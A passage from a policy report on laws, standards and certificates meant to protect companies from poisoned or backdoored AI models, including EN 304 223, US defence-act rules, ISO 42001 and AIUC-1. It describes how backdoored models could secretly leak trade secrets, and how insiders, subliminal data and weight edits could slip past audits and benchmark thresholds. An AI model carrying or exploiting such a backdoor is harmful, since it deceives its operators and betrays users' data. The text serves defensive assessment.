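In December 2025, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted a standard that covers the uses Article 15 leaves out. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, applies to any AI system intended for deployment, whatever its purpose. It builds on a UK government code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting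 standards. The ETSI standard is not a law, so companies follow it by choice or because a customer's contract requires it.

The standard assigns duties by role. A developer creates or adapts a model, and a system operator deploys one. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and runs it is both, so it can't leave the developer's duties to whoever made the base model. The table shows the provisions most relevant to poisoning. To conform, a company must meet the provisions marked "shall", while those marked "should" are recommendations.

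| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Check and clean the data; record where public data came from, how the developer obtained it and how the model uses it | Record the web address and the time of collection |
| Model origin | Publish hashes of any model components given to others; keep an inventory and control versions | Be able to restore a known good version |
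| Supply chain | Assess the risks of outside components; justify in writing the use of any poorly documented or poorly secured model, and add controls | Make sure that outside providers follow the standard |
| Testing | Re-run evaluations on released models before using them; test the system before deployment | Use independent security testers; test again after major updates |
| Operation | Give the system only the permissions it needs; log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour, including signs of data poisoning |

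Several of these, such as the hashes and the limits on permissions, would help against attacks described earlier. ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned training data only after training, "if at all", so it wants them to record the web addresses their data came from. They can then check whether a reported attack reached their data. If researchers announced that 250 poisoned pages had been online for a week in March, a developer with such records could find out in hours whether it had collected any of them.

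The testing provisions are weaker because the standard doesn't specify which evaluations to re-run. A company could meet the requirement by repeating the developer's own benchmarks, which rarely reveal a backdoor. The standard also doesn't require a comparison with the declared base model, the check Microsoft recommends most strongly.

The rule on poorly documented models lets a company use a checkpoint from an anonymous uploader if it writes down why, assesses the risk and adds controls. ETSI's example of a reason is that no other supplier exists. The rule could still prevent some bad choices, because an engineer who has to write the justification will often find that the developer's official release would work. ETSI also notes that some of the developers' duties apply less to systems with open-source models. A volunteer who uploads a compressed copy of a model is unlikely to keep an audit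 trail for the people who download it.

A separate ETSI document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing systems against each provision of the standard. Some checks are simple, such as whether the hashes and logs exist. But the standard also requires developers and operators to design systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks", and it defines data poisoning as one of those attacks. Taken literally, this means systems must resist poisoning, which no assessor could confirm for a large language model. ETSI itself acknowledges that AI systems carry a higher level of risk even with controls in place. An assessor would therefore have to judge whether the company's precautions were sensible.

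A company that conforms to EN 304 223 doesn't necessarily comply with the AI Act either. ETSI lists the Act only as background reading and doesn't present the standard as a way to meet Article 15.

### US defence contracts

The annual US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, deals with AI security inside the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) and at the companies that sell AI to it.

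*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the US Department of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a policy on the security of its own AI. The policy must cover model tampering, supply-chain attacks and malicious code in model files. It must also set standards for testing and auditing systems to protect them from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The department also had to send two congressional committees a report on its current practices by 31 August, including the risks of using models from foreign countries of concern. Neither the policy nor the report appears to be public, but Congress did not require the department to publish either one, so it may have met both deadlines.

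*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the US Department of Defense to create a security framework for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI the department acquires. The framework must address data poisoning, tampering, insider threats and theft. The material it protects includes model weights, training data and the software used to evaluate the model. The department must then write the framework's practices into its purchasing rules, with the strictest security for the most capable systems.

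Section 1513 is narrower than the term "defence contractors" suggests. It probably doesn't cover a chip designer that sells chips to the military and uses an AI assistant to design them, because the company isn't supplying the assistant. A fault hidden in the design could still end up in military equipment.

Progress has been slow. As the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *CMMC for AI?*, Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. It required only a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. In July, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) still described the framework in *The NDAA* as yet to come. They contrast the law with a January strategy memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that included the line "speed wins". But the law also requires the department to weigh better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, so light rules would be consistent with it.

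The department has also suspended part of the programme that section 1513 is supposed to extend. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive information. Its second phase would have introduced certification by outside assessors and was due to start on 10 November 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The department halted that phase on 13 July (McDermott, *FAR Council speeds up CUI Rules while DoW slows down*, 2026). A Department of War contracting memo (2026) shows that contractors must still meet the underlying security requirements, but that purchasing offices may ask for self-assessments. If the AI framework takes the same approach, contractors could end up assessing their own defences against poisoning.

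A separate assessment of the department's own models is further off. Basumallik and colleagues report that a team has until June 2027 to design it and until January 2028 to apply it to major systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year. Like DoorDash's spending threshold, this cutoff is based on how much a system is used, not how sensitive its data is. A House Armed Services Committee draft for fiscal 2027 proposes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If the programme covers poisoned models, it could provide some of the missing evidence on real attacks.

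### A ban based on who made the model

The defence act's only firm prohibition is based on who developed a model. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* requires the department to remove, within 30 days, any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High Flyer. It also bars contractors from using that AI for work on a defence contract. The chip designer therefore could not use DeepSeek's models to work on a military chip, even though section 1513 probably doesn't cover the designer. The department can grant waivers for purposes such as research and security testing.

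The Secretary of Defense may extend the ban to other developers that are based in China or appear on certain government lists, but only by issuing guidance about models that pose a risk to national security. In its July memo, the Department of War told contracting officers to treat Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, as a Chinese military company for most purposes. This makes Qwen eligible for exclusion under section 1532 but does not exclude it automatically.

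A ban of this kind is easy to state and requires no technical test. It removes the risk that the named developer planted a backdoor, but only if contractors can recognise its models. The ban covers "successor" AI developed by DeepSeek, but the act doesn't define the term or mention models that other companies build from DeepSeek's weights. A contractor that buys a coding tool with an undisclosed base model could break the rule without knowing it. The ban also doesn't address poisoning by anyone other than the developer.

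### NIST's overlays and pre-release access

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay is a selection of those controls adapted to one kind of system, and NIST is writing overlays for AI. The planned overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The project page has used the abbreviation COSIS since October 2026, and older documents use COSAiS.

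The most recent document on NIST's project page for the overlays is *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline from January written for discussion before the first public draft. It covers predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts equipment failures, so companies that use language models will have to wait longer for relevant guidance. The finished overlays will be voluntary, and NIST says organisations can use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they find useful. However, Congress told the Pentagon to base its contractor framework on NIST's SP 800 series where feasible, so the overlays could later become contract terms.

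An overlay lists precautions and does not test any model. NIST has experience with backdoor tests through TrojAI, which its *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) list as a separate project. But TrojAI tests detectors and doesn't examine commercial models for their buyers.

The government can also examine some models before release, with their developers' agreement. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit.

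The order doesn't mention backdoors. It calls for a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models the framework covers. Such a benchmark measures how much damage an attacker could do with a model. A model with weak hacking capabilities would fall below the threshold even if it had a backdoor. Government experts could search a model for triggers while they have it, but the order doesn't require them to, and it provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers, not with customers. A model's participation in the framework is therefore not evidence that anyone has checked it for poisoning.

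### Process rules and the case against them

The table compares the rules by whom they bind and how those organisations show that they comply.

| Rule | Who has to act | From when | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Mostly self-assessment; an outside body for some products |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Any developer or operator that adopts it | Available since December 2025 | Assessment against the provisions, if a customer asks for it |
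| Defence act, section 1512 | The Department of Defense | Policy due 16 June 2026 | Report to Congress |
| Defence act, section 1513 | Companies that supply or host the department's AI | No date set | Not yet decided |
| Defence act, section 1532 | The department and its contractors | Within 30 days of 18 December 2025 | Not using the named developers' AI |
| NIST overlays | Nobody, unless a contract requires them | Not finished | Not applicable |
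| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Framework due within 60 days of 2 June 2026 | Giving the government access |

None of these laws or standards requires a European chip designer with no Pentagon contracts to check its design assistant for poisoning. The company can adopt EN 304 223 voluntarily and ask its suppliers to do the same.

Apart from the ban on named developers and the access scheme, these rules require or recommend precautions and records, and an organisation can comply with all of them while running a poisoned model. There is a good argument for writing rules this way, because no scanner can certify a model as free of backdoors. A law that required such proof would either keep every large model off the market or, more likely, lead suppliers to buy scans that prove little.

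Process rules can instead require measures that are known to work against particular attacks, such as hashes and limited permissions. They also stay useful longer, because a duty to assess new threats still makes sense after attackers learn to evade current detectors. If a backdoor causes harm, the records kept under these rules help investigators trace it and identify anyone who skipped a check.

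The objection to process rules is that a company may treat the paperwork as the goal. Suppose a drug maker downloads a stranger's improved version of a popular model. It writes a justification, completes a risk assessment, repeats the published benchmarks and switches on logging. An assessor finds every document in order. If the stranger added a Lazarus edit, these steps would probably not reveal it before deployment, and staff may now trust the model with more data because it has passed an assessment. Such rules also give a supplier little reason to improve its checks, since one that finds 30 per cent of backdoors satisfies a duty to "test" as well as one that finds 90 per cent.

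This weakness is serious, but it is a better reason to make the rules more specific than to replace them with a demand for proof. A rule could require anyone who deploys a fine-tuned checkpoint to compare it with its declared base model, or to explain in writing if no trustworthy copy exists. It could also require suppliers to report which attacks their checks cover, how many poisoned and clean models they tested the checks on, and how many mistakes the checks made. A buyer can evaluate a check using published counts of hits and false alarms, like those for Microsoft's trigger scanner, but not using a statement that the supplier "conducted appropriate security testing".

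## Certificates a company can ask for, and what one for IP holders would need

A company that can't judge a supplier's checks itself can ask for a certificate, a statement by an independent body that a product or organisation meets a published standard. How much a certificate reveals about poisoning depends on what the body examined.

### What a certificate can cover

Saffron Software, the invented supplier of the cookery assistant, could seek three kinds of certificate to reassure its customer. An auditor could certify the company itself, after checking that it has sensible policies and follows them. An auditor could also certify the process that produced the assistant, after checking which base model and data went into it and who could change them. A laboratory could certify one checkpoint, identified by its hash, after comparing it with the base model and searching it for triggers.

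If an employee adds the custard backdoor to next week's release, Saffron's organisational certificate stays valid, because the auditor never examined that file. A certificate for a checkpoint would expose the change, since the hash would no longer match, but Saffron would need a new certificate for every honest update. A certificate for the process can cover many releases, and the process might stop the employee. It would probably not stop a reader who sends in poisoned letters, because Saffron would record them correctly and train on them.

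A certificate can also cover a deployed system, which includes the model and its tools, permissions and instructions. This suits agents, because permissions determine how much harm a payload can do. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI and AIUC-1 covers a deployed agent, but neither certifies a checkpoint.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit by an accredited certification body. The auditors first review the system's documents and design, then check how well it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

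Accreditation means that an outside authority has checked the certifier. American, Dutch and British authorities, for instance, have accredited the British certifier BSI for this standard, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

An annex to the standard lists controls, and an organisation has to justify any it leaves out. Those most relevant to poisoning cover data origin and quality, AI system testing, event logs and supplier management. These would help a company trace poisoned data after someone discovers it. But the standard requires no particular test for backdoors and sets no minimum detection rate. Saffron could meet the control on data origin by recording that 5,000 letters came from readers, and the one on testing by asking the assistant a set of cookery questions.

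A company can replace the model without losing its certificate, because the certificate covers the management system. The company follows its own procedure for such changes, and the auditors may not see the records until the next annual visit. Developers, as well as their customers, can hold the certificate. Anthropic, for example, announced its own in January 2025, but this doesn't mean an auditor searched its Claude models for triggers.

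HITRUST, an organisation that certifies information security, offers an AI security certification that is closer to what a buyer worried about poisoning would want. Its requirements include change control over models, a recorded link between each model and its dataset, and checks on the origin and integrity of AI assets. An auditor who applied them strictly could find an unrecorded change to a model, but not poison in a dataset that was accurately recorded.

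### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), lists all 51 of the standard's requirements. None mentions training-data poisoning or backdoors by name. Several would still help against these attacks, but the checks on the model itself are optional.

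| Measure in AIUC-1 | Status | Value against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's access to data that its task requires | Main | Limits what a payload can reach |
| Restrict the agent to approved tools and log their use | Main | Can block a payload or leave evidence of it |
| Have outsiders test the agent's use of tools every three months | Main | Can find weak restrictions, but is unlikely to include an unknown trigger |
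| Run adversarial tests every three months | Main | The examples are all attacks through the input, such as prompt injection |
| Assess suppliers of base models | Main | Covers data handling, security and compliance, but not hidden behaviour |
| Check the model's hash or signature | Optional | Can expose a replaced or altered file |
| Scan model files for malicious payloads | Optional | Finds malware, but not necessarily a learned backdoor |
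| Run the agent's code in isolation | Optional | Limits the damage |

One requirement covers trade secrets, but its main control is to tell staff not to enter them into AI systems. A chip designer that wants AI help with its layouts can't follow that advice. Technical measures to detect proprietary information in a model's output are optional.

An external auditor examines the applicant's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first authorised auditor, and BSI now offers the audit too. Certification takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, a customer-service agent that holds the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, provided the certified agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months.

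Under AIUC-1, a certified company that chooses a new model should run its own tests and have a named person approve the change before deployment. The next outside test may not happen for up to three months. The standard also suggests formal approval for changes that move evaluation scores by about 10 per cent. An insider who replaced the model with a Lazarus-edited copy might not reach that threshold, because Zeng and colleagues reported only smaller benchmark changes for such edits.

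The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has since joined the scheme. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organisations call their joint certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used report on a service company's general controls (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The combination gives a buyer a fuller view of the vendor, but unless it adds new tests, it is no more likely to find a backdoor than AIUC-1 alone.

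### Insurance and the certifier's incentives

AIUC also offers liability insurance for agents. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the cost and availability of the cover depend on the audit results, so safer agents get better terms. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIUC's founders argue that standards, audits and insurance together give companies the confidence to adopt AI. The insurance gives suppliers only a weak incentive to check for poisoning, because the standard doesn't require a search for triggers and a supplier that pays for one has little reason to expect a lower premium.

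In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser raises three concerns about the scheme. Two are that the vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses its own auditor. The one he considers most serious is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance those certificates make possible. He compares this with the credit rating agencies that gave inflated ratings to paying clients before the 2008 financial crisis.

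AIUC's founders reply that the company has a reason to be strict because it would bear losses on certified agents. This argument is weaker for backdoors than for visible failures. When an agent gives customers wrong refunds, somebody complains and makes a claim, but if an agent secretly copies a circuit layout, the victim may never find out, in which case the insurer pays nothing.

A company's existing insurance may not cover AI. Traverse Legal's *AI Insurance Requirements* reports that since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding claims tied to generative AI from general liability policies. Other insurers now cover AI explicitly. HSB sells small and medium-sized companies a policy that covers lawsuits over their use of AI (PropertyCasualty360, 2026). CFC has written AI into its intellectual property insurance (Recamara, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its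 IP policy*, 2026).

A chip designer should ask whether such a policy covers the loss of its own secrets, whose secrecy no payment could restore, or only claims that others bring against it. It should also ask what proof the insurer would want, because showing that a model leaked a layout could be very difficult.

### Tampering by a developer's own staff

A developer can protect its weights perfectly from theft and still release a poisoned model. In a 2026 essay, Banerjee, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains why with information security's standard distinction between confidentiality, which means keeping information secret, and integrity, which means keeping it free of unauthorised changes. Measures that stop people from taking the weights out do not stop an employee from adding bad examples to the training data, and somebody who poisons web pages never needs access to the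 weights.

Banerjee says *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, makes a strong case for confidentiality, but points out that no equivalent framework exists for integrity. The report grades defences by how capable an attacker they should stop. Buyers have no similar scale for comparing developers' defences against tampering.

He considers post-training a promising target for insiders. The data mostly comes from private sources, so an attacker needs inside access, which also lets the attacker study the filters and design examples to evade them. Some poisoned data would look harmless even to a careful reader. In one experiment that Banerjee describes, researchers told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers also began to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned owls. This works only when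 both models share a base model, which an employee of the developer could easily arrange.

Banerjee is less worried about direct changes to the weights, which he says are fairly easy to detect. His examples, setting weights to zero and adding random noise, leave clear signs. But Lazarus edits are much harder to notice from a model's performance, so he probably underestimates the risk of direct changes. Comparing the model with a checkpoint saved before the edit should reveal them, but Banerjee suspects that developers in a hurry may skip such checks.

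An audit of a developer's defences against insiders could start with a list of everyone who can change the training data, the filters or the weights. The auditor would then check whether each change needs a second person's approval, whether anyone on the list can alter the logs, and whether the hashes match from one stage of training to the next. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* already gives auditors procedures for examining training-data controls and development practices. NIST's guidance on AI risk, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, recommends checking that suppliers' staff undergo security screening.

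Documents only show what should happen, so the auditor could also run drills in which a trusted employee tries to slip harmless, marked examples into the training data. If the developer caught all 20 attempts, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that the developer catches at least 86 per cent of attempts of that kind, though a real insider might be more inventive than the employee in the drill.

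Banerjee also suggests running all the training data through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour. If the poisoned examples contain the trigger, this could activate the backdoor and identify the trigger. The developer would need a copy of the data that nobody could have altered, and might need to know which behaviour to look for. Running the data through a model once takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so the check is far more practical for fine-tuning data than for pretraining data.

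Even a perfect defence against insiders would leave a model vulnerable to text from the public web. According to Banerjee, Grok 4 learned to drop its safeguards when given a short phrase associated with a security researcher. The researcher's prompts for evading safeguards were common in the model's training data, and there is no evidence that anyone planned the effect.

### Government laboratories and shared reporting

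Government laboratories could test models for companies that lack the staff or access to do it themselves. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already evaluate models, but their published tests of Chinese models did not search for planted triggers. A service for industry would need to add that search and give customers the results. The laboratory could publish the hash of every checkpoint it tested, the kinds of attack it looked for, and its error rates on models it had poisoned itself.

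A certificate for IP holders could build on existing work. NIST ran sealed tests of detectors in the TrojAI programme. The *SAFE-AI Full Report* from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, sets out a method for assessing AI systems against threats that include poisoning and models of unclear origin.

A public laboratory doesn't depend on repeat business from the developers it examines, and it may know from intelligence work which industries foreign states are targeting. But a government that promotes its own AI industry has an interest in which models pass, so a Dutch or Taiwanese chip designer might reasonably want a second opinion. The joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3 shows that two governments can evaluate a model together.

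In its submission, AIUC proposes splitting the vetting of models in finance. Authorities and industry would arrange consistent disclosures from developers, advance notice of changes, and shared examinations that many customers could rely on. Each bank would then check the system it deploys. Neither AIUC nor Banerjee proposes a certificate specifically for firms with trade secrets, but this division would also suit chip designers and drug makers. Companies in each industry could jointly pay for one thorough examination of a popular base model without showing one another their data.

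AIUC also wants companies to describe incidents and near misses in the same terms. A report would give the source of the failure, the consequence, how long detection took and which control limited the loss. A report on a poisoned model should also include the checkpoint's hash and the models it descends from, so that others can check whether they use it. Companies will hesitate to reveal that somebody stole their designs, and AIUC accepts that any such system has to protect confidential and legally privileged information.

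Shared reporting is more useful if companies test separately. Suppose ten companies use the same poisoned model, and each runs a different search with a 30 per cent chance of finding the backdoor. If the searches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one company finds it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. If all ten rely on one such search, the chance is still 30 per cent. AIUC, which sells certification, warns that relying on a few assurance providers or methods can create "correlated false confidence". Pooled testing should therefore use several methods, and companies that can afford their own tests should keep running them.

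### A chip designer's three options

Suppose a chip design company wants an assistant that can find faults in unreleased layouts. The company could use a vendor's interface, download open weights and run them in isolation, or fine-tune a downloaded model on its old designs. It would need a different certificate for each option.

When a designer uses a model through a vendor's interface, the certificate should identify the exact model version and require the vendor to give notice before changing it. It should also attest that the vendor doesn't keep the designer's layouts or train on them, and that no single employee can alter the model unnoticed. An auditor with access to the vendor's systems could verify most of this, and hardware attestation could show which version is running. A government laboratory could test the weights if the vendor agreed to share them in confidence.

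The combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 review is probably the nearest existing product, but the designer would have to make sure the review covers the model it uses. That model could still contain poison from the public web or, unless the laboratory happened to find it, a backdoor that the vendor planted. The layouts would also leave the designer's premises, so the designer would rely on the vendor's security as well as its honesty.

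**With downloaded weights**, the certificate should cover one checkpoint. It should give the file's hash, the declared base model, the results of comparing the checkpoint with that base model, and the error rates of any scans. Any competent laboratory could do this without the developer's permission, and the designer could use the hash to confirm within minutes that it had the same file. If the designer compressed the model afterwards, the compressed copy would need its own tests.

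A separate security test could verify the isolation. The tester would try to send a harmless file from the assistant's machine to the outside world, including through shared drives and approved services. Isolation would not prevent sabotage, which needs no connection, or rule out poison in the developer's official release.

**With in-house fine-tuning**, the certificate should cover the training process. It should record the hashes of the base model, the training data, the code and the finished model, and list everyone who could change them. An outside auditor could repeat the training on the designer's machines and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences. If the designer won't show old layouts to an outsider, a separate internal team could do the same work, though customers would give its findings less weight.

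ISO/IEC 42001 would give the designer a structure for this process, but the designer would have to add the specific checks. The certificate would not establish whether the base model was clean, or whether an employee with legitimate access had added bad examples before anyone calculated the hashes. The finished weights would also contain traces of the old designs, so a base model built to leak its fine-tuning data could expose those designs if outsiders could query the assistant.

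For unreleased layouts, the second option is the best place to start because it keeps the designs on the premises and lets the designer itself check more of the evidence. Fine-tuning is worth the extra risk only if tests show that the ordinary model misses too many faults. In every case, the designer should send the assistant's suggestions through its normal design checks, since no certificate would rule out sabotage.

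### Objections to certification

Models change faster than auditors test them. If a vendor releases a new version every six weeks and an outside auditor tests one every 13 weeks, the tested version is in use less than half the time. AIUC recommends that banks define in advance which changes call for a reassessment, including a new model version or further fine-tuning, and repeat only the affected checks. This works well for permissions and logs, which may stay the same when the model changes. It saves less work on a search for backdoors, because even a small update could introduce one. The vendor would have to compare the new weights with the certified ones or repeat the search.

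A certificate may also make people careless. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a model is poisoned, and the model passes a test that finds 30 per cent of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. The chance that it is poisoned falls only to

(0.01 × 0.7) / (0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99) ≈ 0.7 per cent

If the company responds by giving the model access to five times as much valuable data, its expected loss rises to about three and a half times what it was. AIUC replies that certificates should inform a company's judgement and never replace it. That is sound advice, but a purchasing department may rely on the certificate alone. This mistake would be harder to make if the certificate listed the detection rate and the attacks covered.

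Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test. A buyer worried about poisoning should also ask which of the optional model checks the supplier adopted.

Small developers may struggle to pay for a certificate. *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) reports that startup founders had mixed reactions to AIUC's certificate when it launched. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason to get it is that buyers ask for it, though early adopters may also gain customers' trust. AIUC says checks should match the risk and companies should be able to use equivalent methods. A firm like Saffron could let its customer repeat the fine-tuning on 5,000 letters, which might cost less than a certificate and give the customer stronger evidence. For a large base model, a shared examination would spread the cost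 over many customers.

The last difficulty is how much a tester should reveal. Publishing every prompt would let an attacker make sure that a poisoned model passes, but buyers need some information to tell a good test from a bad one. AIUC-1 restricts access to detailed test records, and AIUC argues that buyers need to know an assessment's scope, methods, findings and limitations. A laboratory can meet both needs by keeping its prompts secret but publishing its error rates and the kinds of backdoor it tried the prompts on.
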